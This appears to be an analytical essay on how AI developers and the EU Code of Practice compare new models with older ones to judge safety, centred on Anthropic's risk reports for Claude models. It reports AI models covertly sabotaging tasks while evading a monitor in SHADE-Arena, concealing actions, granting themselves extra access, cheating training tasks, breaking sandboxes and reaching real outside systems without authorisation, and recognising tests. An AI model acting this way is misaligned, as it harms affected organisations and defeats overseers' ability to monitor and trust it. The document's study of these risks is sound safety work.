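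Even a precise figure for agreement would be a poor measure of accuracy. When two reviewers give different answers to a yes-or-no question, one of them must be wrong, so their error rates must add up to at least their rate of disagreement. Agreement doesn't put an upper limit on their error rates, because reviewers who share a bias can agree on a wrong answer.

More agreement can mean less protection. Suppose each reviewer misses 10% of the bids that should be disqualified. If their mistakes are independent, they disagree on 18% of those bids and both miss 1%. If the AI misses the same bids as its human partner, they never disagree on them, but both miss 10%. The second pair scores better on a consistency test but lets through ten times as many bad bids.

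Agreement is still useful for some purposes. A sudden rise in disagreement after a software update would be a good reason to investigate, and a low rate of disagreement means that officials have fewer disputes to settle. The team could have supported the broader claim that the new process is as safe and fair as the old one by planting known faults in the synthetic bids and counting how many each pair caught. It could also have changed only the bidder's name or size and checked whether the scores changed. The IDx-DR trial dealt with a similar problem by having experts grade a more thorough eye examination.

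### Where the human baseline runs out

A human baseline works best when the system does a job that people already do, at a similar pace, and makes mistakes that people can notice in time.

Comparing a system with the people it replaces stops working when the system does something no person can do. In 2018, Google researchers showed that software could usually tell a patient's sex from a photograph of the retina, which eye doctors could not do. Any software that does better than chance is "no worse than a human" at this task, so passing the comparison means almost nothing. Comparing harms, however, sets too strict a standard. Somebody could use such software to learn private facts from anonymous eye scans, and because the human baseline for that harm is zero, no useful version of the software could match it.

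The human error rate can be an inadequate baseline for an AI system used at scale, even when the task is ordinary. If human reviewers wrongly reject 1% of a million bids a year, their 10,000 mistakes are scattered, and a company that loses in one city may win in the next. If one AI system reviews every bid and also wrongly rejects 1%, the total is the same, but the same kind of company may lose everywhere. Similarly, human drivers rarely all make the same mistake when traffic lights fail, but when a power cut put out lights in San Francisco in December 2025, many of Waymo's cars stalled at junctions at around the same time.

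Speed matters because many safeguards depend on people being slow. If a human intruder needs two weeks to work through a company's network, its security staff have that long to notice. If a system succeeds just as often but finishes in an hour, the staff have almost no time, and a comparison of success rates would not show this large loss of protection.

One way to check whether a human baseline still applies is to ask whether a larger group of people could do the same work in the same time, and whether there are records of what happens when they do. Driving easily passes this test, since about 20,000 Americans drive as far in a year as Waymo's cars had driven in total by June 2026. Breaking into thousands of networks within an hour fails because, even if enough skilled people exist, there is no record of them doing it.

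## The EU Code and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 report: conditions that end a comparison

A developer that compares a new system with an older one, or with human workers, may keep relying on the comparison after it stops being valid. To guard against this, the developer can write down in advance what would end the comparison, and two documents from 2025 do this for AI models. The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI sets criteria for treating a new model as no riskier than an earlier one. Anthropic's pilot risk report on Claude Opus 4 lists changes that would stop the report from applying to later models.

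### The Code's reference models

AI developers can follow the Code to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Independent experts drafted it, and the European Commission published it on 10 July 2025. Signing is voluntary. In *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), the Commission lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI among the signatories, while xAI has signed only the chapter on safety and security. That chapter applies to developers of the most advanced models. The experts who led its drafting assumed it would cover about 5 to 15 developers, according to their statement in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*.

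The chapter covers "systemic risks", meaning large-scale harms specific to the abilities of the most advanced models. Developers must always consider four of them: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks or accidents; loss of control over a model; large-scale cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. A developer may release a model only after determining that the risks are acceptable. It sets its own criteria for acceptable risk, mostly as capability levels similar to capability thresholds.

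A comparison with an earlier model can replace some of the outside checks in this process. The earlier model has to be a "safe reference model" for the risk in question, and the new one has to be "similarly safe or safer". Appendix 2 of the chapter, in the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, defines both terms. A reference model must meet three criteria:

1. Either it went on the market before the Code came out, or its developer has completed a full risk assessment, found the risk acceptable and sent a report to the AI Office, the EU body that oversees these models.
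2. The developer knows enough about the model's design, abilities, tendencies and safeguards. The Code assumes this for a developer's own models.
3. There are no other reasonable grounds to believe that the model's risk is unacceptable.

A model released before July 2025 can thus qualify as a reference without a full assessment under the Code. American medical devices from before 1976 posed a similar problem, but the problem should fade faster for AI. A new frontier model will usually be more capable than any model from before the Code, so its developer won't be able to use those models as references.

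The new model must then meet three criteria of its own:

- **Scenarios.** After looking for risks, the developer does not reasonably foresee any "materially different systemic risk scenario" compared with the reference model.
- **Benchmarks.** The new model scores no higher than the reference on any relevant, state-of-the-art, lightweight benchmark, within a negligible margin of error. The developer may disregard a minor increase in ability that does not materially raise the risk.
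- **Known differences.** The developer knows of no difference in design, abilities, tendencies, access to tools or safeguards that could foreseeably cause a material increase in risk, and has no other reasonable grounds to expect one.

Developers must also leave a safety margin for measurement errors and for gaps in what they know about the reference model.

Under the Code, the criteria apply to each systemic risk separately. A new model may be similarly safe for biological weapons but not for cyberattacks, and an improvement in one cannot make up for a decline in the other. Even within cyberattacks, one materially different scenario ends the comparison. The Code is therefore close to the pathway reading of "no less safe", except that it allows immaterial increases in risk.

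Such allowances could add up if each similarly safe model became the reference for the next. Requiring a newer reference model to have completed a full assessment should limit this, but the Code does not make clear whether an assessment that used the exemptions counts as full.

### How a new capability fails the criteria

Suppose the reference model can find flaws in software but needs an expert to turn them into an attack, while the new model can break into a well-defended network by itself. The new model fails all three criteria for cyberattacks, and failing any one would be enough to end the comparison. An attack without an expert is a materially different scenario, the new model scores higher on hacking benchmarks, and the developer knows about the difference in ability.

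Other changes are harder to classify. If a model becomes more reliable at long tasks, the benchmarks will show it only if they include long tasks. If a model becomes much cheaper to run, its scores may not change, so the developer has to recognise that attackers could now use it on a larger scale. A new ability to compose music would probably not end the comparison, because it has no obvious connection with a systemic risk.

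A developer cannot call a model similarly safe to its predecessor if the model's dangerous abilities have clearly grown, even if its safeguards are better. For example, even if monitoring stopped most break-ins, the model would still score higher than its predecessor on hacking benchmarks. The developer could still release the model after showing that the remaining risk was acceptable.

An upgrade to an existing model may fall under a different rule. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), a template for developers, quotes Commission guidelines that treat any later work on a model's large pretraining run (its initial training on a huge body of data) as part of the same model. If more training or a new tool materially changes what the model can do, the developer must complete a full assessment and update its report before releasing the change. This rule would cover giving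 a model access to a user's email.

### What the developer loses

Developers of a similarly safe model do not have to arrange an independent evaluation of the risk before release. After release, they do not have to give outside evaluators free access to the model, its reasoning or the version with the fewest safeguards. They also do not have to publish a summary of their report on the model. If the model is similarly safe for every systemic risk, they do not have to send the AI Office a new report every six months.

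A model that fails the criteria loses this relief but is not barred from the market for that reason alone. With or without the relief, the developer must assess the risks and report to the AI Office. A developer that relies on a comparison must explain in that report how both models meet their criteria. If the reference model later loses its status, the developer has six months to find another or to complete the parts of the assessment it skipped.

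The exemptions make sense for small updates, where an outside evaluation would probably repeat the last one. But they mostly remove outside scrutiny, which is one of the better ways to discover what a developer has overlooked. A developer that misses a dangerous new ability may conclude that the model is similarly safe, and the outside evaluators most likely to catch the mistake may never test the model. The FAA's heavy delegation to Boeing employees had a similar weakness.

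### What the criteria could miss

All three criteria depend on what the developer foresees, tests or knows. An ability nobody has noticed does not lead the developer to consider a new scenario, does not count as a known difference, and raises a benchmark score only if some benchmark tests it. The American nuclear rule is stricter as written but has the same weakness.

Common benchmarks leave out several of the abilities that matter most here. *Bench-2-CoP* (Prandi, Suriani and colleagues, 2025) used a language model to sort 194,955 questions from six public benchmarks by the capabilities and tendencies that the Code tells developers to consider. None tested whether a model could evade human oversight, copy itself or develop AI autonomously. On average, 61.6% of the relevant questions in a benchmark concerned models making up facts and 31.2% concerned unreliable performance. However, the six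 benchmarks were mostly general tests of knowledge and reasoning, and the Code calls for benchmarks relevant to each risk. The study is good evidence that developers cannot rely on the usual public tests, but it does not rule out the existence of more specialised ones.

Even a specialised benchmark can only test for dangers its designers thought of. In *The Role of AI Safety Benchmarks in Evaluating Systemic Risks*, a study for the Commission's research centre, Vanschoren (2025) warns that fixed benchmarks may miss unforeseen harms from advanced abilities. He recommends also having experts try to provoke harmful behaviour, and monitoring models after release. In his survey, benchmarks for cyberattacks were quite mature, while those for manipulation were at an early stage. A benchmark can also become too easy. If the old and new models both score 98%, the new one passes even if it could solve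 far harder problems.

The Code deals with part of this problem by requiring open-ended testing for unexpected behaviour. It also requires developers to state in each report the foreseeable conditions under which their reasons for accepting the risk would no longer hold, and to update the report if one of those conditions occurs. Anthropic's work on Claude Opus 4 gives a detailed example of what such conditions might look like.

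### The continuity argument for Claude Opus 4

Anthropic published its report on 28 October 2025, as practice for a requirement that its own policy would apply to more capable models. The report assesses "sabotage risk", the risk that a model acting against its developer's intentions would contribute significantly to a later catastrophe. Anthropic (2025) considered nine general routes to such an outcome, including interference with safety research and leaks of confidential information, and judged the risk from Opus 4 to be very low but not negligible. In *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) said they avoided the term "safety case" because they were describing the existing risk, not claiming to have met a level set beforehand.

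The report's conclusion rested partly on three claims about Opus 4: it was unreliable at complex tasks that took more than tens of minutes, could not reliably hide its reasoning during such tasks, and was unlikely to have stable dangerous goals. Tests and Anthropic's experience with earlier models, especially Claude Sonnet 3.7, supported each claim.

The argument from Sonnet 3.7 starts from the premise that Anthropic's models improve gradually. Opus 4 differed from Sonnet 3.7 only moderately in design and scale, so Anthropic thought it unlikely to differ dramatically in ability or style of reasoning. Sonnet 3.7 also had a long record. Customers had used it very widely, and Anthropic's staff had used it for programming on the company's research systems. Researchers had spent at least several person-years looking for signs of dangerous goals in it, and Anthropic knew of no viable attempt at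 sabotage by the model.

Anthropic drew four conclusions from this record:

- Sonnet 3.7 was poor at scheming without leaving evidence. A moderately better model would probably also have exposed itself at some point in testing.
- Earlier models had behaved much the same after release as they had in tests. If Anthropic's training tended to produce models that pretended to be safe during tests, their behaviour should have changed once they were in use.
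- Sonnet 3.7 did not seem to hide steps of its thinking in text that people couldn't understand. Opus 4's training and written reasoning were similar, so it probably didn't either.
- Sonnet 3.7 had run or graded some of the safety tests on Opus 4. Its good record made it less likely that it had quietly falsified the results, although Anthropic relied mainly on human checks for this.

The second conclusion is indirect, because it concerns the training methods and says little about any ability that first appeared in Opus 4.

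Anthropic did not claim that Opus 4 was at least as safe as Sonnet 3.7, and one of its tests suggests that such a claim would have failed. In that test, SHADE-Arena, a model works on an ordinary task while secretly trying to complete a harmful one. It succeeds if it finishes the harmful task without making a monitor, here Sonnet 3.7, suspicious. The table shows how often each model succeeded.

| Where the model could reason | Sonnet 3.7 | Opus 4 |
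|---|---|---|
| In text that the monitor could read | 11% | 0% |
| In a hidden scratchpad | 16% | 26% |
| In neither | 11% | 17% |

Opus 4 was better than Sonnet 3.7 at covert sabotage in two of the three set-ups. It scored zero in the third because it kept mentioning the harmful task in its reasoning, even when told not to. Anthropic considered all these rates low enough to support its claim that Opus 4 could not reliably deceive people during complex work. Sonnet 3.7's results were therefore evidence about Opus 4, but not the standard Opus 4 had to meet.

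### The conditions

Small changes in a model's final training can greatly affect its behaviour, so Anthropic did not assume that its conclusions would carry over to later models. It listed 13 claims that the report depended on, each with one or more examples of events that could undermine it unless further investigation showed otherwise. The table paraphrases seven of these examples.

| Claim | Example of what could undermine it |
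|---|---|
| No new ability makes the safety tests unreliable | Reasoning improves on Opus 4 by at least three months of progress at the early-2025 rate |
| No new ability makes the safety tests unreliable | A qualitatively different way of reasoning moves much more of it out of readable text, in a model that performs at least about as well as Opus 4 |
| Progress is gradual | The model has at least five times the reinforcement-learning episodes of the last covered model in real use, or pretraining gains worth a fivefold increase in computing |
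| Tests can detect the ability to deceive | With a new method, a model fails less than half as often as Opus 4 on a sabotage test |
| The model is not hiding its abilities | Performance on risky tasks peaks early in fine-tuning, then declines for no clear reason |
| Many people can see what the model does | Fewer than 25 technical staff can see its behaviour in a setting where sabotage is possible |
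| No other major AI developer uses the model at scale | Credible information shows that one does |

In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks and receives rewards for good results. Each attempt is called an episode. A developer can count episodes and estimate gains from pretraining without knowing what the model has learned. Anthropic can therefore find that a condition has failed before anyone recognises a new capability, which is not possible with tests that cover only known dangers. However, the episode count is a crude measure because an episode might last a minute or a day, and a model could learn much more from longer episodes without any increase in their number.

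The baseline for the fivefold limit changes with each model. If three models in a row each have four times as many episodes as the one before, none exceeds the limit, but the third has 64 times as many as Opus 4. The condition on reasoning helps with this because its baseline is always Opus 4, but it is less precise because Anthropic did not specify which tests would measure three months of progress.

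The condition for sabotage tests allows a large increase in success before it ends the comparison. Opus 4 failed in 74% of its SHADE-Arena attempts with a hidden scratchpad. To meet Anthropic's example condition, a later model would have to fail in less than 37% of attempts, or succeed in more than 63%. It could double Opus 4's success rate from 26% to 52% without meeting the condition, and Anthropic would then have to rely on another condition to notice the increase.

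Several conditions concern how the model is used and overseen. If a government began to rely heavily on Claude for important decisions, or Anthropic stopped having people check critical security work, the report might no longer apply even to Opus 4. These conditions guard against the kind of mistake reviewers made with the 737 MAX's unchanged sensor.

### Which later models the report covered

Anthropic had released three newer models by the time it finished its Claude Opus 4 report. Anthropic found that the report covered Claude Opus 4.1 but not Claude Sonnet 4.5 or Claude Haiku 4.5.

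An appendix reviews all 13 claims for Opus 4.1. Anthropic had repeated some of its safety tests before release and found no major new concerns. The new model was moderately better at working independently but no better at the covert tasks in SHADE-Arena, and its way of reasoning had not changed significantly. The release did not affect most of the claims about security and outside use. Anthropic expected the two models to behave alike because of how it had built Opus 4.1, though it withheld some details of the comparison.

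Anthropic gave a much shorter explanation for the other two models. Sonnet 4.5 had additional capabilities, and both models showed more evaluation awareness: they more often recognised when someone was testing them. Anthropic said it would have to make at least minor revisions to the report before it could cover them.

Evaluation awareness is an unusual new capability because it makes the evidence about every harm pathway harder to trust, even when it opens no pathway itself. A model that recognises a test may behave well only for the test. Anthropic's numerical examples don't mention evaluation awareness, but the company could still exclude the two models because it had written down the broader claim behind the examples, that no new ability made its safety tests unreliable. Haiku 4.5 might have passed if Anthropic had set only numerical limits.

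Both excluded models were improvements in some respects. Anthropic described them as progress towards using more training aimed at good behaviour. It had also moved away from training that might discourage a model from revealing harmful thoughts in its written reasoning. A model can therefore behave better than its predecessor and still fall outside the predecessor's safety argument. Claude Mythos Preview was a clearer example in 2026, when better behaviour came with higher risk.

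### METR's review

Anthropic asked its own stress-testing team and METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, to review the report. METR had no financial relationship with Anthropic, according to *Lessons Learned from the First Misalignment Safety Case*. METR saw the full text and could question staff. In its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), METR agreed that the risk from Opus 4 was low, that the report covered Opus 4.1, and that the risk would also be low for other models that met the conditions.

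METR was less convinced by Anthropic's argument that Opus 4 could not hide dangerous goals for long because it would have to plan the deception in text that people could read. METR thought the model might have learned during training to keep quiet about such goals without any written planning, and that it might also recognise tests without mentioning them. Anthropic's safety tests would then be weaker evidence than the company believed.

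METR still considered this unlikely, partly because of Opus 4's limited abilities and partly because of experience with earlier models. The reviewers therefore relied on the continuity argument where the tests were weakest, although they could not fully check it. Anthropic gave them its estimates of how much more effective computing power (a measure that counts better methods as well as more hardware) had gone into Opus 4 than into Sonnet 3.7, but METR could not directly verify the figures. The public version of the report omits them, a decision METR agreed with while noting that the figures mattered to its assessment.

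The review did correct at least one important assumption. Anthropic had first told METR that its training put negligible pressure on the model's written reasoning. When METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated, found that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised parts of the report. Such pressure can teach a model to leave incriminating thoughts out of its reasoning. Under the EU Code, a developer that considers its model similarly safe can skip the independent evaluation and so lose a chance to find errors of this kind.

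### Who decides, and what follows

In both cases the developer first judges whether the conditions are met. A company that uses the Code's exemptions must justify them to the AI Office, which can examine whether the company is meeting its legal obligations. Anthropic wrote its own conditions, decided which models met them and chose METR as its outside reviewer. METR could publish its disagreements but could not make Anthropic change the report or withhold a model.

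The Code covers a wider range of harms than Anthropic's report, which leaves out misuse by criminals. But the Code gives no figure for how much a model may change. It relies mainly on test scores, backed by the developer's judgement about scenarios and known differences. Anthropic also considers how much training a model has had, who uses it and whether the tests still work.

This matters most for a model that scores lower than its reference but recognises tests more often. It would pass the Code's benchmark criterion, though its scores might be low because it recognised the tests. The developer would have to treat the greater awareness as a known difference that materially increases the risk. The Code directs developers to consider whether a model can recognise an evaluation, but it does not specify when a change in that ability should end a comparison. Anthropic treated the increase in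 Haiku 4.5 as enough to end one.

A failed condition has clearer consequences under the Code, because the developer must then bring in the outside checks it would otherwise have skipped. Anthropic's conditions only determine whether the existing report still applies. For changes well beyond some of the report's limits, Anthropic expected to revise the whole report and approve it again, but it set no deadline and did not promise to delay a release until it had done so. Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5 had already been released when Anthropic announced that the report did not cover them. This broke no rule, because the report was a pilot that Anthropic's policy did not yet require.

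The conditions also suggest that such a comparison will not last long. A frontier developer that wants a noticeably better model every few months will often exceed three months' worth of progress in a single release. The comparison is therefore useful mainly for modest updates such as Opus 4.1, and a major release needs a new assessment. Anthropic wrote a separate sabotage report for Claude Opus 4.6, which METR (2026) also reviewed. New assessments also take time. More than two months passed between the cutoff for most of the evidence on Opus 4 and the report's publication, and in that time Anthropic released both models that the report could not cover.

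## Claude Mythos Preview and its successors: better behaviour, higher risk

In February 2026, when Claude Opus 4.6 was its most capable model, Anthropic rated the risk of sabotage by its models as "very low but not negligible". Two months later it gave a much stronger model, Claude Mythos Preview, to a small group of customers. Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) described Mythos Preview as apparently the best-aligned model the company had released, but rated its risk as "very low, but higher than for previous models".

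Anthropic therefore accepted that Mythos Preview was riskier than Opus 4.6 and defended the limited release by arguing that the risk was still very low.

### Why the risk rose

The April update covers harmful actions that a model takes on its own, such as tampering with AI safety research or planting weaknesses in code. Such an action does harm only if the model attempts it and the attempt succeeds despite the company's monitoring and security. Anthropic assessed these two conditions separately.

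Better alignment makes a model less likely to attempt harmful actions, but an attempt is more likely to succeed if the model is very good at programming and hacking, because those skills also help it get around restrictions. If a new model attempts harmful actions half as often as its predecessor but succeeds three times as often when it tries, the risk per task rises by half, and heavier use raises the total risk further.

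Anthropic was also giving Mythos Preview harder work with less supervision. In February it had described Opus 4.6 as capable, though not fully reliable, at many tasks that take a specialist hours, and for Mythos Preview it changed this to "hours or days". Staff used Mythos Preview widely in research, model training and security, sometimes without frequent human involvement. The model had no permission to manage access controls, but it had the opportunity to take most of the harmful actions on Anthropic's list. Anthropic could not dismiss any of them on the grounds of limited permissions alone.

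The model behaved better, but not perfectly. It sometimes took worrying steps to get past an obstacle, and during training it sometimes gave itself more access when blocked. In rare cases, earlier versions had actively concealed what they were doing. Anthropic saw no sign of consistent hidden goals, since the bad actions all seemed to be attempts to finish the task.

Anthropic had improved its monitoring since Opus 4.6, which counted in the new model's favour. It had also found errors in its own training, monitoring, evaluation and security. For example, it checks practice tasks before training for any that reward cheating. The check caught many, but the model trained on the ones it missed. Anthropic did not think these errors made Mythos Preview significantly dangerous, but it said the same standard of care would not be enough for more capable models.

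Anthropic soon became more cautious about those future models. When it first published the update on 7 April, it said it had "an achievable path" to keeping risks low. Three days later it limited this claim to the kinds of misbehaviour it had already found in Mythos Preview. The narrower claim is easier to defend, because a plan for fixing known faults offers little assurance about faults a stronger model might introduce.

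### Less weight on earlier models

Anthropic again used a continuity argument, this time based on Opus 4.6 and earlier models. It had seen no warning signs of dangerous goals while those models were in heavy use, and it did not think they were good enough at deception to hide such goals reliably.

The gap in ability between Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview was larger than the gaps between previous releases, so Anthropic gave this argument less weight than before. It still gave the argument some weight because it thought the reasoning held for the parts of development that matter most for alignment.

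That is a reasonable compromise, but the jump in capability weakens some parts of the argument more than others. A model that is better at hacking may have had much the same alignment training, so its predecessors' record is still some evidence about its goals. The record is poor evidence that anyone would notice if the new model misbehaved. Anthropic found it very unlikely that models up to the level of Opus 4.6 would be so wary of being caught that they misbehave only in ways nobody notices for months. For a more capable model, the argument has to rely more on direct tests of its ability to deceive.

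A second piece of evidence became less convincing for the same reason. Anthropic's researchers had tried to produce misaligned models on purpose and found that small changes to normal training did not readily cause subtle or consistent misalignment. They ran these experiments on versions of Claude Sonnet 4, a much weaker model, and Anthropic said this significantly limited its confidence that the findings applied to Mythos Preview.

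### How large was the jump?

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, examined the public evidence on the model's hacking ability in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (June 2026). It found a real jump in the model's ability to exploit software flaws, about seven months ahead of the trend. It found less clear evidence that the model was much better at finding flaws in practice.

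An attacker needs to find a flaw and turn it into a working attack. Companies often know about a flaw for some time before everyone has installed the fix, and they are safer during that time if few people can exploit it. A model that is much better at exploiting flaws makes this period more dangerous, even if it finds no new ones.

Anthropic's later test results also suggest that most of the gain came with Mythos Preview. Its successor, Mythos 5, scored far above Claude Opus 4.8 on tests of skills such as writing exploits, but only modestly above Mythos Preview, according to Anthropic. In its report on Claude Opus 4, Anthropic had treated three months of progress in reasoning as a possible reason to reopen its conclusions. Seven months ahead of trend in one skill is a different measurement, but it is clearly more than a modest update.

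### Project Glasswing

Anthropic first responded to the new ability by restricting who could use it. Under a programme called Project Glasswing, it gave Mythos Preview to selected organisations so that they could fix flaws in their own software before attackers had a similar tool.

The restriction also reduced the number of harm pathways Anthropic assessed, from eight in February to six in the April update. Two of the February pathways were sabotage inside other AI companies and inside major governments. With so few outside users, Anthropic considered the risk from outside use small enough to leave out in April. The April rating therefore would not have applied to a general release of the same model.

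Keeping a model from the public reduces the number of people who can misuse it, but the number of attacks this prevented is much harder to estimate because it depends on what attackers could do with other tools. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, later listed the delay to Mythos among safety decisions that had cost the company commercially. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, accepted that these decisions were expensive but thought other legitimate considerations had forced Anthropic to make several of them. A high cost is evidence that a company takes a danger seriously, but it does not show that the company's response worked.

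Limited access has two weaknesses as a safeguard. It does not reduce the risk from a developer's own use of the model, which was the subject of all six pathways in the April update. It also leaves the developer with a less complete record of problems when the next model arrives, because a few selected customers will run into fewer of them than the public would.

### Sending risky requests to an older model

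In June 2026 Anthropic released its next model in two forms. Anthropic said it had lifted certain safeguards in Mythos 5 and released it only to a small number of trusted partners, starting with those in Glasswing. Claude Fable 5 was for general use and came with classifiers, programs that detect requests in high-risk areas such as biology and cybersecurity. When they detect a cybersecurity request, the older Claude Opus 4.8 answers it instead.

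Someone who asks Fable 5 for help with a cyberattack should get only the help that Opus 4.8 would have given. This is a clever way to handle a capability that the older model lacked, because it should keep the cyberattack risk close to Opus 4.8's while users still get the stronger model for everything else.

The arrangement's safety depends on how many dangerous requests the classifiers miss. Suppose the new model's help is 20 times as harmful as the old one's, and 1% of dangerous requests reach it. Expected harm is then 0.99 × 1 + 0.01 × 20, or 1.19 times its previous level. To keep the increase to 5%, the classifiers could miss only about one dangerous request in 380. A bigger jump in ability would require more accurate classifiers. And if Opus 4.8 was already too dangerous in some respect, matching its level of risk would still be too dangerous.

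Anthropic reported that Fable 5 performed about as well as Opus 4.8 on cybersecurity tests because the classifiers effectively detected cybersecurity work. Internal and external teams also tried to defeat the safeguards. The similar scores are good evidence that the classifiers recognise typical hacking tasks, but weaker evidence that they would catch real attackers, who have a reason to make their requests look harmless.

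A classifier also has to be switched on. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes a gap that Anthropic disclosed in August 2026. Filters meant to stop its models from helping to build biological weapons did not run on the contractors' chats from May 2025 to April 2026. These were different filters, and contractors are a different group from the public, but accuracy tests would not have revealed the gap because they don't check whether a filter is running throughout the service. A similar gap would be more serious with newer models, since Anthropic thought that Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced groups trying to cause harm.

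### From "very low" to "low"

Anthropic published its next Risk Report on 14 August 2026, covering the period up to 15 July. The report focused on Mythos 5 and an unreleased model the company called Model 2. It raised the risk rating for misalignment in high-stakes settings to "low".

| 2026 report | Main models | Pathways assessed | Honest mistakes by the model | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| February | Opus 4.6 | 8 | Included | Very low but not negligible |
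| April | Mythos Preview | 6 | Excluded | Very low, but higher than for previous models |
| August | Mythos 5, Model 2 | 8 | Excluded | Low |

The ratings are hard to compare directly because Anthropic changed what it was rating. The April assessment was narrower than February's in two ways but still gave a higher rating, which makes that increase more convincing. Part of the August increase could come from the return of the two missing pathways.

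Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* reports that Anthropic cited a different reason, recent cybersecurity incidents. According to the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz in *Anthropic Risk Report*, Anthropic's individual claims implied that the risk was still very low, but the company settled on "low" because it had become less certain. These explanations are compatible, since an incident can weaken a safety argument without making catastrophe much more likely. But "low" and "very low" have no numbers attached, so nobody can work out how much of the change came from each cause.

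Anthropic had also become less sure of what its models could do. Its "most concrete task-based evaluations" no longer detected gains in ability, a problem it had anticipated in February. Other measures gave mixed results. On a measure of how well a model could substitute for Anthropic's researchers, Mowshowitz reports 54.8% for Mythos Preview, 50.3% for Mythos 5 and 62.8% for Model 2. On a broader index of ability, Model 2 was only 1.5 points ahead, or about a month of progress. Anthropic judged the improvement in Model 2 to be noticeable but smaller than that from Opus 4.6 to Mythos Preview.

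A continuity argument depends on measuring the step in capability from one model to the next. In April, Anthropic gave the argument less weight because it could see that the step was large. If its best tests can no longer measure the size of a step, Anthropic does not know how much weight to give the argument.

Even so, Anthropic relied partly on its experience with earlier models, and the most relevant experience was limited. It had released Mythos Preview only to selected customers, and Fable 5 had been public for just five weeks when the period covered by the report ended.

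### The incidents

On 30 July Anthropic disclosed three cases in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' computer systems during cybersecurity tests, and it later found a fourth. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that the same outside partner had built all four tests. In the partner's set-up, Claude was told it was in a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration error had connected it to the real internet.

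Anthropic had found the first three cases by searching about 141,000 transcripts. That search missed some transcripts, and the fourth case turned up in August while staff were gathering material for METR. The company then scanned roughly 481 million transcripts and had Claude review the 9.2 million that looked relevant. It found no other cases as serious.

The fourth case dated from January 2026 and involved an early version of Opus 4.6, the model whose record supported the continuity argument for Mythos Preview in April. The case shows that a developer can describe a model's record as clean partly because nobody has checked where the problems occurred. It does not refute the continuity argument, which was about hidden goals and behaviour after release.

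The UK AI Security Institute had a similar experience with Mythos 5. It set the model a hacking exercise on a simulated network and deliberately gave it internet access. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in nine of 43 runs, the model went beyond the exercise in ways that affected real people and organisations. Neither Glasswing nor Fable 5's classifiers could have prevented any of these incidents, because testers turn off the cyber safeguards to measure a model's full ability.

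Anthropic's explanation changed over time. In a letter to Congress that it later walked back, it said the incidents were "best understood as a consequence of the misconfiguration". The configuration error explains how Claude reached the internet, but not what it did there, and the British test had no such error. Nathan Calvin, who works on AI safety policy, criticised the letter, and Amodei agreed that Anthropic could have handled it better. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), Anthropic blamed a security failure and two alignment problems: motivated reasoning and a willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task.

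Anthropic had already described both problems in the safety documents for earlier models, so the new models could become more dangerous without any new kinds of bad behaviour.

### Criticism from outside

Mowshowitz thought that current models were probably not hiding dangerous goals, but that Anthropic was too confident in its reasons for believing so. Much of the August argument assumes that the company would notice serious misbehaviour, yet it did not notice that models were reaching the internet during tests until events at OpenAI prompted it to look. Anthropic's later search of 481 million transcripts shows that it can find such cases afterwards, but not that it would catch them as they happen.

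The argument depends most on the claim that Anthropic's models are unlikely to be good at evading oversight without leaving evidence. If they were good at it, clean test results, few alerts from monitoring and the good record of earlier models would be much weaker evidence of safety. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic acknowledges that many of its other claims would fail if this one did. He also suspected that Anthropic was giving too much weight to earlier models.

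Mowshowitz found it odd that Anthropic still left cyber risks out of its core threat models, which were misalignment, automated research and biological or chemical weapons. He understood the argument that cyberattacks alone may not be catastrophic enough. But leaving them out means that the ability behind Project Glasswing affects the ratings mainly when a model uses it without being asked, while a criminal's use of it isn't covered.

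In October, METR reviewed the section on misalignment. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, called their work relatively lightweight because they had seen only Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic had the right to veto or redact the review but removed nothing. According to Mowshowitz's summary, METR doubted the methods but agreed that the risk was low.

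METR had much wider access when it studied how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the July models had been low, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for automated research. When a developer's clearest tests have stopped registering progress, the developer can easily be unsure whether a model has crossed a capability threshold.

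Outsiders can check only part of METR's reasoning. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) notes that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the reviewers had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information that could speed up other AI developers. METR said much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and researchers on both sides were very uncertain about it.

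### Claude Mythos 5.2 and the suspicion of being tested

Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.2 in November 2026 and rated its risk of unsafe behaviour in high-stakes settings as low. One of its tests measured the habit of going too far to finish a task. The model worked in a deliberately weakened sandbox, a closed environment that is supposed to keep it away from other systems. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) gives the share of scenarios in which each model used credentials or files from outside the sandbox:

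| Model | Share of scenarios |
|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 39% |
| Opus 5.5 | 3.3% |
| Mythos 5.2 | 3.1% |

At face value, the rate fell more than twelvefold from Mythos 5 to Mythos 5.2. However, Mythos 5.2 voiced suspicion more often than other recent Claude models that it was being tested, and Anthropic said this made its real-world behaviour harder to predict. The UK AI Security Institute similarly reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that, in one of its own tests, a pre-release version of Mythos 5.2 considered the possibility of being in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases.

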